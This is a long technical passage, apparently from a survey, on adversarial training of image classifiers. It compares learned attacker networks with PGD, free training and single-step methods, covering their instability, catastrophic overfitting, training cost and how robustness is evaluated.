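Each step multiplies the distance from the saddle point by √1.01, so after 100 steps the distance has grown by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64. The players go around the saddle point about once every 63 steps. Jiang and colleagues use a step size of 0.0001 and describe the path as a circle. It is still a spiral, but each lap widens it by only 0.03%.

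The circling happens because each player responds to the other's current position. While x is positive, y rises, and a rising y pushes x down. By the time x reaches zero, y is near its peak and pushes x below zero. If the players take turns, so that y's step uses the new x, the path stops drifting outward but still loops around (0, 0) without getting closer.

A small change to x's loss fixes this. Add half the squared gradient with respect to y, with a weight of 1. That gradient is x, so x's loss becomes xy + x²/2, and the updates are

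$$x'=x-0.1(y+x)=0.9x-0.1y,\qquad y'=y+0.1x$$

The matrix of this update has eigenvalues 0.95 ± 0.087i, whose squared magnitude equals the determinant, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91. Over 100 steps, the iterates shrink by a factor of roughly 0.91⁵⁰, or 0.009. Starting from (1, 0), the exact distance from the origin after 100 steps is 0.011.

For a penalty weight γ, the determinant is 1 − 0.1γ + 0.01, so the path shrinks only if γ is greater than the step size, 0.1. At exactly 0.1, the penalty only cancels the outward drift.

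### Penalizing the attacker's gradient

Hamm and Mehra arrive at the same penalty by asking how the attacker will respond to the classifier's next update. Let R(θ, φ) again be the average loss under attack, and let φ\*(θ) be the best attacker for classifier θ. The classifier should lower R(θ, φ\*(θ)), whose gradient is

$$\frac{dR}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial R}{\partial\theta}+\Big(\frac{\partial\phi^*}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial R}{\partial\phi}$$

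Ordinary alternating training keeps only the first term. Nobody can compute φ\* exactly, so Hamm and Mehra replace it with a single gradient step from the current attacker, φ + σ ∂R/∂φ, where σ is the attacker's step size. Differentiating that step with respect to θ gives

$$\frac{dR}{d\theta}\approx\frac{\partial R}{\partial\theta}+\sigma\,\frac{\partial^2R}{\partial\theta\,\partial\phi}\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial\phi}=\nabla_\theta\left[R+\frac{\sigma}{2}\left\|\frac{\partial R}{\partial\phi}\right\|^2\right]$$

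The penalty is large when a small change in φ would make the attack much stronger, so it steers the classifier away from weights that make the attacker easy to improve. The derivation sets the penalty's weight to σ, which would only cancel the drift in the xy game. Hamm and Mehra used a weight of 1. They list a learning rate of 0.001 for the attacker, but they trained it with Adam, which rescales its steps, so the learning rate and the penalty's weight aren't directly comparable.

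Wang and Yu add the same term to their classifier's loss with a weight of 0.01. Their reasoning is that if a classifier update leaves the attacker with a steep gradient, the attacker can quickly undo the gain, and training zigzags. They avoid computing second derivatives by using a finite difference:

$$\frac{\partial^2R}{\partial\theta\,\partial\phi}\,v\;\approx\;\frac{\nabla_\theta R(\theta,\phi+hv)-\nabla_\theta R(\theta,\phi)}{h},\qquad v=\frac{\partial R}{\partial\phi}$$

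Here h is a tenth of the attacker's step size. The formula compares the classifier's gradient under the current attacker with its gradient under a slightly improved one.

Wang and Yu point out that the penalty is zero at a true saddle point and so doesn't move it. But it is also zero wherever the attacker has stopped learning for some other reason, such as saturated outputs. The classifier could in principle lower the penalty by cutting off the attacker's gradient instead of becoming robust. Testing with a newly trained attacker guards against this to some extent, and Hamm and Mehra did so. Their MNIST error rates were:

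| Budget η | New AttNet: with penalty | New AttNet: plain alternation | FGSM: with penalty | FGSM: plain alternation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| 0.2 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 10.9% | 9.6% |
| 0.3 | 1.8% | 3.2% | 11.6% | 15.8% |
| 0.4 | 36.4% | 89.7% | 7.9% | 33.4% |

At η = 0.4, which is ε = 0.2 on the usual 0–1 pixel scale, the classifier trained with plain alternation misclassified 89.7% of digits under a new attacker, no better than random guessing. The penalty reduced the error rate to 36.4%, but it made almost no difference at the two smallest budgets.

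The penalty made no difference on CIFAR-10 either. At η = 0.05, the error rate under a new AttNet was 23.9% with the penalty and 23.8% without it, and the two methods were within a point at the other three budgets. AttNet is so weak on CIFAR-10 that neither classifier did much worse than on clean images, so there was little instability to reduce. The evidence for the penalty therefore comes mostly from one budget on an easy dataset. Wang and Yu found the penalty sufficient to stabilize their training, but all their main experiments include it.

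### Eighty rounds of FGSM and retraining

Circling also happens when each side responds fully before the other moves. Hamm and Mehra's repeated FGSM training, which alternates a new attack with a full retraining, is an example. They kept the perturbed images from earlier rounds, so they could test each classifier on old attacks as well as new ones. These are MNIST error rates at η = 0.4:

| Classifier | Round 1 attack | Round 2 attack | Round 80 attack | New FGSM attack |
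|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.5% | 80.6% | 12.2% | 98.5% |
| After round 1 | 1.7% | 89.8% | 10.2% | 89.8% |
| After round 2 | 68.1% | 2.2% | 9.2% | 68.6% |
| After round 80 | 68.8% | 33.0% | 2.9% | 3.1% |

In the early rounds, each classifier resists the attack it has just trained on but fails against the next one. Retraining on the second attack also undoes most of the classifier's resistance to the first, raising its error rate on that attack from 1.7% back up to 68.1%.

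At round 80, a new FGSM attack with η = 0.4 caused only 3.1% errors, but the perturbations from round 1 still caused 68.8%. Those perturbations came from the undefended network, so a transfer attack beat a white-box one, which is a symptom of gradient masking. New FGSM attacks also became weaker at larger budgets, which is another bad sign. They caused 11.7% errors at η = 0.1 and 3.1% at η = 0.4. Hamm and Mehra call the final classifier moderately robust to other FGSM attacks. That seems fair at η = 0.1, where none of the FGSM attacks they report caused more than 11.7% errors, but not at η = 0.4. A new AttNet caused 78.6% errors at η = 0.1 and 100% at η = 0.4.

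On CIFAR-10, training had not stabilized after 40 rounds. At η = 0.05, a new FGSM attack produced an error rate of 53.3% after the first round, 50.1% after the second and 58.8% after the fortieth.

Smaller steps helped against FGSM on MNIST. When Hamm and Mehra recomputed the FGSM perturbations throughout training instead of only after each full retraining, the highest error rate under any of their FGSM attacks at η = 0.4 fell from 68.8% to 35.5%. Adding a penalty on the loss gradient with respect to the pixels, the FGSM counterpart of the penalty on φ, reduced it to 22.1%, but a new AttNet still caused a 100% error rate on that classifier. An attacker network that updates with every batch has the same advantage over full retraining if its updates are large enough to keep up with the classifier.

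### When the classifier outruns the attacker

Wang and Yu found that their classifiers overpowered the attacker when both networks took one step at a time. This led training to false saddle points, where the attacker only seemed unable to improve. A training program that monitors only the size of the attacker's gradient would accept such a point as a solution.

To address this, they took five gradient steps on the attacker for every classifier update, all on the same 64 images. They reasoned that repeating the batch would let the attacker learn directly which perturbations raise the loss on those images. However, the attacker may overfit to those images and lose the gain on the next batch. On MNIST, they ran five of these five-step updates per classifier update, or 25 gradient steps, which they say made the classifier more robust.

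Five steps per batch may have prevented the attacker from collapsing completely. However, a new attacker of the same design cut the finished CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 53.68%, so the original attacker was not close to its best.

### Saturated and repetitive outputs

An attacker can also lose the ability to change its perturbations. This is a risk with tanh, which pushed most values to exactly −1 or 1 when Baytaş and Deb tried it. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh rounds to 1, and its slope to 0, once its input passes about 9. A pixel whose input is past that point passes no gradient back to φ. If a classifier update reverses the best direction for that pixel, the attacker can correct it only through weight changes from other pixels or images.

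Saturation becomes a problem when the perturbation stays the same while the classifier changes. Saturation alone doesn't make an attack weak, since FGSM also pushes nearly every pixel to the limit. Tracking how many perturbation values change sign between checkpoints, on a fixed set of images, is therefore more useful than counting saturated values.

Loss of variety is harder to establish. Baytaş and Deb expected an attacker trained on cross-entropy to settle more readily on one subtle perturbation. On CIFAR-100, replacing their optimal-transport objective with cross-entropy lowered the classifier's accuracy from 48.16% to 42.28% under PGD-20, and from 40.60% to 30.32% under 20 steps of the Carlini-Wagner attack. That fits their expectation, but they measured the variety of the perturbations only for the optimal-transport version, so the cross-entropy generator may have been a worse attacker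 for some other reason. An entropy term like that of Dong and colleagues works against both saturation and loss of variety.

### Missing or blurred gradients

Jiang and colleagues trace a different kind of instability to the attacker's input. When their full-resolution attacker received only the image, the trained classifier had 0.01% accuracy under PGD-20. Adding the classifier's gradient to the input stabilized this attacker, but not a smaller one that downsamples the image partway through.

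They suspect that downsampling discards information the attacker needs. This is plausible because the gradient's sign can change from one pixel to the next, and a low-resolution layer blurs that detail. They stabilized the smaller attacker with a skip connection that passes the original image and gradient directly to the last layer. That layer can then quickly learn something close to FGSM, whatever state the rest of the network is in.

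Stable training did not make the small attacker as useful as the large one. The table shows the accuracy of the resulting classifiers:

| Dataset and attacker | Full resolution: PGD-20 | Full resolution: Carlini-Wagner | Downsampling: PGD-20 | Downsampling: Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one step | 51.17% | 53.50% | 53.02% | 42.72% |
| CIFAR-10, two steps | 54.32% | 57.07% | 46.12% | 40.82% |
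| CIFAR-100, one step | 28.67% | 29.65% | 27.37% | 23.14% |
| CIFAR-100, two steps | 31.03% | 32.28% | 20.23% | 22.70% |

On CIFAR-10, the classifier trained with the one-step downsampling attacker is slightly more accurate under PGD-20 than the one trained with the full-resolution attacker, but almost 11 points less accurate under Carlini-Wagner. Adding a second step improved results with the full-resolution attacker but worsened them with the downsampling attacker, whose CIFAR-10 classifier also lost 10 points of clean accuracy. Using the same flawed network twice may compound its errors. Jiang and colleagues describe the instability but don't plot it, so it isn't clear whether the attacker collapsed suddenly or never learned much.

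### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training fails in a similar way without any attacker network. In a CIFAR-10 run from *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, accuracy under FGSM jumped on both training and test images around epoch 13, while test accuracy under 10-step PGD fell sharply. The same happened with a one-step version of the DeepFool attack. The paper therefore defines the failure as overfitting to a weak training attack, which also describes a classifier that has adapted to a collapsed attacker network.

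The causes differ, though. FGSM has no weights and always uses the current gradient, so it can't be outdated. It relies instead on the loss being nearly linear around each image. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) describes how the loss suddenly becomes strongly curved, which makes FGSM ineffective within a few iterations. An attacker network can fail gradually, because its weights fall behind the classifier. It can also recover with enough training, whereas FGSM keeps applying the same rule.

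A stronger attack can also help single-step training recover from catastrophic overfitting. According to *ZeroGrad* (2021), Li and colleagues checked robustness at every batch and found short episodes of catastrophic overfitting even in runs that ended well. They proposed switching to PGD training whenever an episode began.

Researchers were still trying to explain the failure in 2026. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare it to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a classifier output a particular label. They find patterns that work across images and differ by class. Because FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, the classifier can use the perturbation as a clue to that label. Their fixes include fine-tuning the affected classifier, reinitializing some of it,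 and restraining unusually large weights. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes the failure to a drift in the weights that doesn't show up in the training loss.

If the backdoor account is right, label-fed attackers should be especially prone to the problem, since a classifier could easily learn to recognize one pattern per class. But in Wang and Yu's comparison, the label-fed generator gave slightly better robustness than the other three.

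### Learning rates, extra steps and restarts

Most remedies are meant to bring the attacker closer to its best response before the classifier is updated. The xy game shows why this should work and why separate learning rates may not be enough. If x takes steps of size a and y takes steps of size b, simultaneous updates multiply the distance from the saddle point by √(1 + ab). This factor is greater than 1 for any positive a and b, so changing the learning rates can slow the outward spiral but not reverse it.

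The result changes if y has to stay between −1 and 1, much as tanh limits an attacker's output. If y updates fast enough, it goes straight to the limit with the same sign as x, and x's loss becomes |x|. With a step size of 0.1, x then moves from 1 to 0 in ten steps and stays within 0.1 of zero afterward.

Jiang and colleagues borrow the idea of separate learning rates from GAN training. Their classifier's rate starts at 0.1 and falls tenfold at epochs 30, 60 and 90, while the attacker's stays at 0.001. The attacker's rate therefore goes from a hundredth of the classifier's to ten times it. Wang and Yu, and Baytaş and Deb, also lower only the classifier's rate. This gives the attacker time to catch up toward the end of training, although Wang and Yu's attacker still hadn't caught up. None of these papers tests the schedule separately from the rest of the method.

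Extra attacker steps are the more direct remedy, but each one requires a forward and a backward pass through the classifier. On MNIST, Wang and Yu's attacker took 25 gradient steps per classifier update, while their PGD training used ten. Updating the attacker more often can also make the classifier less robust, as happened with the generator that Jia and colleagues trained to choose FGSM's starting points.

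Restarting the attacker from new random weights would free it from saturated outputs and false saddle points. Wang and Yu's newly trained attacker is good evidence that a restarted network can find attacks the old one missed. But restarting takes a lot of training. Hamm and Mehra trained each new AttNet for 30,000 iterations, compared with 100,000 for the whole joint training run. A new attacker also starts out weak, so the classifier's training would have to pause or use PGD in the meantime.

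### Keeping a population of attackers

A restart discards the old attacker, and the 80-round contest shows that forgetting old attacks is dangerous. Double-oracle training keeps earlier attackers and classifiers. It measures the loss for every attacker-classifier pair and uses a linear program to find the best random mixture for each side. Each side then trains a best response to the other's mixture and adds it to its collection. The process stops when neither side can gain much from a new addition.

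In the contest, for example, the round 1 classifier has an error rate of 1.7% against the round 1 attack and 89.8% against the round 2 attack at η = 0.4. The round 2 classifier's error rates against the same attacks are 68.1% and 2.2%. If the defender uses the first classifier 43% of the time and the second 57%, the error rate is 39.7% under either attack, much lower than either classifier's worst case. The attacker's best mixture uses the round 1 attack 57% of the time. The defender would next train a classifier on perturbations drawn in those proportions, so that it couldn't do well by resisting only one of the attacks.

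*Double Oracle Neural Architecture Search for Game Theoretic Deep Learning Models* (Aung, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies this to adversarial training. Its attackers are stored gradient perturbations, not networks. An automated search chooses the design of each classifier, and the method removes strategies that contribute little to save memory.

On CIFAR-10, their method reached 57.20% accuracy under 100-step PGD, compared with 52.80% for AdvRush, the architecture search it builds on. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from remembering old attacks, since the method also trains and fine-tunes several classifiers. The robustness tests are also limited to FGSM and PGD. On SVHN, accuracy rose from 91.40% under 20-step PGD to 91.83% under 100-step PGD, though a longer attack should be at least as strong.

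Attacker networks might suit this approach better than stored perturbations. Storing perturbations for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images takes about 150 million numbers, while the full-resolution attacker of Jiang and colleagues has roughly 1.5 million weights and also works on new images. The number of pairings to test would still grow with every addition.

### A stored adversary in language model research

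The same problem has come up in research on how language models work. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a small language model into simple components and train a second network to predict which components the model needs for each input. If the predictions are right, switching off any combination of the other components should leave the output almost unchanged. They use an adversary to search for the combination that changes the output most, and train the decomposition to keep that change small.

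Starting a new PGD search for every batch would take too much computation, so Bushnaq and colleagues use persistent PGD. They store the adversary's settings, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how far each component is switched off. They update these settings with three gradient steps on each batch and carry them over to the next. This adversary isn't a network, but it shares the attacker network's weakness because it depends on progress made against earlier versions of its opponent. Bushnaq and colleagues worry that it could get stuck in a local extremum during training, which would make the adversarial loss useless. For evaluation, they therefore start a new adversary on each batch and give it more steps.

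The loss is the KL divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities have moved from the original model's. At the end of training, it was 0.573 under the stored adversary and 0.927 under a new one. This gap doesn't prove that the stored adversary was trapped, because the two tests differ in other ways. For example, during training the adversary acts on a random subset of the matrices at each step.

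A new adversary can also be too weak. In a separate test, the loss rose from 0.83 after 20 steps to 3.84 after 80 and 25.26 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition needn't withstand an unlimited search, since a finely tuned adversary can exploit harmless noise. That argument doesn't apply to robust image classifiers, because their objective covers every perturbation within the budget.

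### Checking the attacker against fresh PGD

Attacker networks need the same check throughout training. At regular intervals, the program should freeze both networks and measure the classifier's loss on one batch of images, first under the current attacker and then under PGD with new random starting points and the same budget. The loss under PGD minus the loss under the attacker is a lower bound on the amortization gap for those images. If the loss under the attacker falls while this difference grows, the classifier is adapting to the attacker rather than becoming robust.

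Wong and colleagues used a simpler version to detect catastrophic overfitting, running 5-step PGD on one training batch at the end of each epoch. Five steps were enough because robust accuracy drops to zero when the failure occurs. Stopping training at that point preserved some robustness even with step sizes that would otherwise have ruined the classifier. A collapsing attacker network may leave subtler signs, so 20 steps would be safer. For the one-step gradient-fed attacker on CIFAR-10, one 20-step check per epoch adds less than 3% to the number of passes through the classifier.

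Comparing two attacks is more informative than monitoring either one alone. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) tracked the difference between a classifier's outputs under FGSM and under 7-step PGD. The difference stayed steady during PGD training but rose rapidly when catastrophic overfitting set in. This happened at around epoch 30 with plain FGSM and epoch 180 with a random start, so a run that looks healthy for 100 epochs can still fail.

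If a gap appears, training a new attacker of the same design against the frozen classifier helps to find the cause:

| Current attacker's loss | New attacker's loss | Fresh PGD's loss | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | High | The attacker is stuck or outdated |
| Low | Low | High | The attacker's design or input is too limited |
| High | High | Low | PGD is too short, or masked gradients mislead it |

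Wang and Yu's CIFAR-10 attacker belongs in the first row, and AttNet on CIFAR-10 in the second. More attacker steps or a restart can help in the first case but not in the second, which needs a different network or PGD perturbations mixed into the training. If all three losses are low, the classifier may be robust, or its gradients may be causing every gradient-based attack to fail. Only a transfer or gradient-free attack can help distinguish these two possibilities.

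## Training time compared with PGD and single-step methods

Speed was one of the original reasons for learning an attacker. With the gradient-fed attackers of Jiang and colleagues, training epochs take roughly half as long as with 10-step PGD. Several other learned attackers make training slower than PGD does, by between 5% and a factor of 16. The fastest robust training methods use no attacker network.

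### Passes through each network

The table gives the number of passes for one batch of images. A pass is one forward and one backward run through a network. These numbers apply when the program treats any gradient it feeds to the attacker as a constant.

| Source of the training perturbations | Classifier passes to find them | Classifier passes only to update the attacker | Classifier passes to update the classifier | Total classifier passes | Attacker passes |
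|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with a random start | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 10-step PGD | 10 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| Naive attacker | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wang and Yu's attacker | 0 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 6 or 7 |
| One-step gradient-fed attacker | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-step gradient-fed attacker | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Dong and colleagues' amortized distributions | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 10-step recurrent optimizer | 10 | 9 | 1 | 20 | 10 |
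| 10-step A² | 10 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 11 or 12 | 1 through each of 10 cells |

Jiang and colleagues train the attacker and the classifier with one loss, so updating the attacker requires no extra classifier passes. Wang and Yu update the attacker five times per batch, which does require extra passes. Training their classifier takes three more, one each for the perturbed images, the clean images and the stabilizing penalty. This brings the total to eight, the same as for 7-step PGD.

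The recurrent optimizer's training objective includes the loss after every step. Xiong and Hsieh's published algorithm evaluates nine of the intermediate images twice, once for the gradient that moves the image and once for the objective. Reusing the first evaluation would in principle reduce the total from 20 passes to 11.

### Measured times

All of these times are for one epoch on CIFAR-10. The PGD baselines use ten steps.

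| Classifier and hardware | Training method | Seconds per epoch | Relative to PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10, one 2080 Ti GPU | Ordinary | 106.5 | 0.08 |
| | Naive attacker | 293.7 | 0.22 |
| | One-step gradient-fed attacker | 617.5 | 0.47 |
| | Two-step gradient-fed attacker | 805.1 | 0.61 |
| | PGD | 1,310.8 | 1 |
| VGG-16, four 1080 Ti GPUs | PGD | 122.2 | 1 |
| | Recurrent optimizer | 268.5 | 2.20 |
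| | L2L-DA | 1,972.4 | 16.1 |
| WRN-34-10, RTX 3090 GPU | AWP with PGD | 920 | 1 |
| | AWP with A² | 970 | 1.05 |

Times are directly comparable only within a group, because the groups come from Jiang and colleagues, Xiong and Hsieh, and Xu and colleagues, who used different GPUs and code. VGG-16 also needs only about a twentieth as many multiplications per image as WRN-34-10. The ratios in the last column are better for comparing across groups, but they also depend on the classifier, because the attacker network accounts for a larger share of the total computation when the classifier is small.

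Over 100 epochs, replacing PGD with the one-step attacker would reduce training time from about 36 hours to 17, and the two-step attacker would reduce it to 22. These savings are much smaller than expected from the number of classifier passes. PGD training took 12 times as long as ordinary training, close to the expected 11, but training with the one-step attacker took 5.8 times as long even though it needs only two classifier passes.

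Part of the difference comes from the attacker network, which takes more computation than its size suggests. It has about 3% as many weights as the classifier but needs roughly 23% as many multiplications, because it applies its weights at full image resolution. When Jiang and colleagues switched to the smaller attacker that downsamples the image, the time per epoch fell from 620 seconds to 480. The full-resolution attacker therefore accounts for at least 140 seconds, which is longer than an epoch of ordinary training. The rest of the difference may come from code that runs separate passes for the two networks' updates.

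A shorter PGD search would also save time. Each classifier pass takes about 119 seconds, so the one-step attacker takes about as long as 4-step PGD, and the two-step attacker takes longer than 5-step PGD but less time than 6-step PGD. Jiang and colleagues compared their attackers only with 10-step PGD, so their experiments don't show whether a learned attacker is a better use of the same time than a shorter PGD search.

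The same question applies to the recurrent optimizer, which takes about as long as 23 steps of PGD. Xiong and Hsieh trained their baselines with only ten steps. With the TRADES objective, the optimizer raised the time per epoch from 189.4 seconds to 443.5, a slightly larger increase.

L2L-DA is by far the slowest, although it needs about as many classifier gradients as 10-step PGD. At every step it runs a convolutional network with 500,944 weights, compared with 120 in the recurrent optimizer, and its diversity loss requires a second set of perturbations. Xiong and Hsieh ran the original authors' code, so some of the gap may also reflect how efficiently each group programmed its method.

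The networks that choose attack settings add less training time. A² adds about 5% to the time per epoch, since nearly all the computation is still in the classifier. Its 20-step attack took 302.5 seconds to generate, compared with 287.8 for PGD. LAS-AT adds about 40%.

### Free adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues removed almost all of the extra training time without using a second network. Their method, free adversarial training, computes the gradients for the pixels and the weights in the same backward pass and updates the perturbation and the weights together.

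One such update would give only a weak perturbation, so the program trains on the same batch m times in a row. Each repetition adds a step of size ε along the sign of the pixel gradient and clips the result to the budget. The last perturbation becomes the starting point for the next batch. The program divides the number of epochs by m to keep the total number of updates the same.

They tested the method on a 32-layer wide residual network:

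| Training method | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: PGD-20 | CIFAR-10: minutes | CIFAR-100: clean | CIFAR-100: PGD-20 | CIFAR-100: minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 | 78.84% | 0.00% | 811 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 | 69.20% | 15.37% | 816 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 | 62.13% | 25.88% | 780 |
| 7-step PGD | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 | 59.87% | 22.76% | 5,157 |

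Free training with eight repetitions (m = 8) produced a slightly more robust classifier than 7-step PGD training and took about a seventh of the time. Increasing m lowers clean accuracy because the classifier trains on the same images many times in a row. The PGD baseline is old and lacks the early stopping and weight decay that later improved PGD training.

Shafahi and colleagues also applied free training to WRN-34-10, the classifier that Jiang and colleagues used. With m = 10 and larger batches, it reached 48.03% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 51.17% when trained with the one-step learned attacker and 54.32% with the two-step one. Free training takes about as long as ordinary training, while training with the learned attackers takes roughly six to eight times as long.

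Free training also made adversarial training on ImageNet practical on modest hardware. Shafahi and colleagues trained a robust classifier in two days on four P100 GPUs, whereas two earlier groups had used 53 and 128 GPUs. The comparison is loose because those groups trained against attacks that aim for a chosen wrong class. Shafahi and colleagues doubted that generator networks would work at this scale, because a generator would have to cover a very wide range of images.

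### Single-step training and its successors

The most useful comparison of single-step methods comes from Pan and Yao, who trained all of them for 100 epochs with the same ResNet-18 and measured the total time. These are their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three runs:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with a random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 1,902 |
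| Free adversarial training | 75.20% | 44.34% | 1,979 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% | 1,941 |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% | 5,612 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.54% | 48.64% | 1,824 |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% | 2,605 |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10% | 2,937 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.36% | 50.49% | 7,027 |

The random-start method of Wong and colleagues is fast but unreliable. Its accuracy under AutoAttack had a standard deviation of 5.33 points across the three runs, a sign that catastrophic overfitting still affects some of them. N-FGSM uses a wider random start, and FGSM-RS-CS is a random-start version designed to converge more smoothly. Both are much more consistent than Wong and colleagues' method and take about as long. GradAlign penalizes differences between the gradients at neighboring points, but the extra computation cancels most of the time saved.

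LIET, from 2025, reduces the information about the correct label that the perturbation can carry. Its accuracy was within half a percentage point of PGD training's, and it took 37% as long to train. On CIFAR-100, it reached 26.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 26.90% for PGD training. NuAT, which limits how much the outputs for a whole batch change under attack, did slightly better than LIET on CIFAR-10 but reached only 14.41% on CIFAR-100.

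*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) presents the strongest method in this line. The method combines a single-step attack with two penalties on differences between the classifier's clean and perturbed outputs. It also keeps a running average of the weights, and replaces the current weights with this average if validation accuracy under 10-step PGD falls more than 8 points below its best value.

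On CIFAR-10, the method reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, essentially the same as PGD training with averaged weights. Training took 1.05 hours, compared with about 2 hours for PGD and 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest earlier single-step methods. The extra time over the single-step methods comes from a third forward pass, which computes the clean outputs. The method also beat PGD training on CIFAR-100 (27.15% against 26.90%) and Tiny ImageNet (20.47% against 19.77%).

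On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed without the reset, and none did with it. Four runs are too few to establish that the reset is reliable, since they are statistically consistent with a failure rate as high as 53%. The outcome also depends on the threshold for triggering the reset. In one run, waiting for a 10-point drop instead of an 8-point drop delayed the reset by an epoch and reduced the final accuracy from 50.61% to 7.94%.

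The penalty weights also need adjusting for each dataset. One penalty's CIFAR-10 setting reduced accuracy to 11.2% when used on CIFAR-100. The time for a single run therefore doesn't include the time needed to find good settings.

*SORA* (2026) tackles this problem with an adaptive step size and one set of hyperparameters for every dataset. The program compares the pixel gradients before and after the attack step and keeps a running score v, which is close to 1 when the gradient has barely changed. The next batch then uses a maximum step size of

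$$\alpha^*=\min\Big(2\epsilon,\;\frac{0.02}{1-v}\Big)$$

At ε = 8/255, any score above about 0.68 gives the largest step, 16/255, and a score of 0.5 gives about 10/255. The program draws a separate step size between zero and α\* for each color value. As in free training, the second gradient comes from the backward pass that updates the weights, so it adds almost no computation.

On CIFAR-10, the step size stays at its maximum for almost all of training, but on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, it keeps changing. The method reached 35.54% accuracy on PathMNIST under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM fell to 1.90%. Good results on CIFAR-10 therefore don't guarantee that a single-step method will work on other datasets, and the same is true of learned attackers.

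Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, adjust the shape of the perturbation instead. They measure how many pixel values effectively contribute to the gradient g:

$$\text{PR}_1=\left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2$$

For a CIFAR-10 image, this number ranges from 1, when only one value has a nonzero gradient, to 3,072, when all values have gradients of equal size. When the number is low, their method shifts from the maximum norm toward the Euclidean norm, so pixels with small gradients change less. They found that catastrophic overfitting occurs mainly under the maximum norm. Their attack still requires only one gradient computation.

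### Whether the learned attackers' saving survives

A one-step gradient-fed attacker can't be faster than FGSM with a random start on the same classifier, because both need two classifier passes and the attacker also needs passes through its own network. At the speed of Jiang and colleagues' PGD runs, an FGSM epoch would take about 240 seconds, compared with 617.5 seconds for the one-step attacker. Even the naive attacker, which gave almost no robustness, took 293.7 seconds. More efficient code could narrow these gaps, but it couldn't make the gradient-fed attacker faster than FGSM.

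The gradient-fed attackers therefore save time only compared with PGD. They are worth using only if they give better robustness than a single-step method, and there is little evidence that they do. Pan and Yao's benchmark includes no attacker network, and Jiang and colleagues' main comparison has no single-step baseline. Relative to PGD, the one-step attacker takes about as long as the 2026 method with weight resets, which is as robust under AutoAttack as well-tuned PGD training.

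Among the slower attackers, A² best justifies its extra training time. It improved accuracy under AutoAttack by about 1 to 2 points on WRN-34-10 and took roughly 5% longer to train. The recurrent optimizer gained 0.3 to 2.1 points in its worst-case tests but more than doubled the training time. L2L-DA is hard to justify because it takes 16 times as long as PGD, especially as Xiong and Hsieh found it less robust than PGD training on VGG-16.

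Shorter training widens the gap further. Pang and colleagues' 15 epochs of random-start FGSM would take about an hour on Jiang and colleagues' GPU, while the one-step attacker took 17 hours to reach its lead of about 4 points. A learned attacker might also work with fewer epochs, but Jiang and colleagues didn't test that.

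## Testing the defended classifiers with attacks they were not trained on

A training attack that is stronger or needs less compute is useful only if the resulting classifier also withstands attacks it was not trained on. Many of the robust accuracies in the learned-attacker papers were measured with one loss function and as few as ten attack steps. When testers use a different loss or more steps, some of these accuracies barely change and others fall by more than half.

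### What a sound test needs

An attack needs enough steps for its result to settle, and evaluators usually check this by rerunning it with several times as many steps. But a high step count isn't sufficient. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps on well-known robust classifiers, and the loss tended to level off too low regardless of the step size.

Auto-PGD starts with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the allowed range. In a 100-step run, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57 and 70, and more often after that. At each check, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the highest loss hasn't increased since. After each halving, it resumes from the point with the highest loss so far.

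Across 43 classifiers, the choice of loss affected accuracy more than the step schedule did. Switching from cross-entropy to the Carlini-Wagner loss lowered average accuracy from 54.84% to 50.42% under PGD at its best fixed setting, and from 54.00% to 49.46% under Auto-PGD. Changing the schedule by replacing PGD with Auto-PGD lowered accuracy by less than one point with either loss.

The Carlini-Wagner loss still depends on the scale of the logits, but the difference of logits ratio (DLR) that Croce and Hein use doesn't:

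$$\text{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Suppose the logits are 10, 8 and 3, and the first class is correct. The DLR loss is then −2/7, and the Carlini-Wagner loss is −2. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves the DLR loss unchanged but changes the Carlini-Wagner loss to −200.

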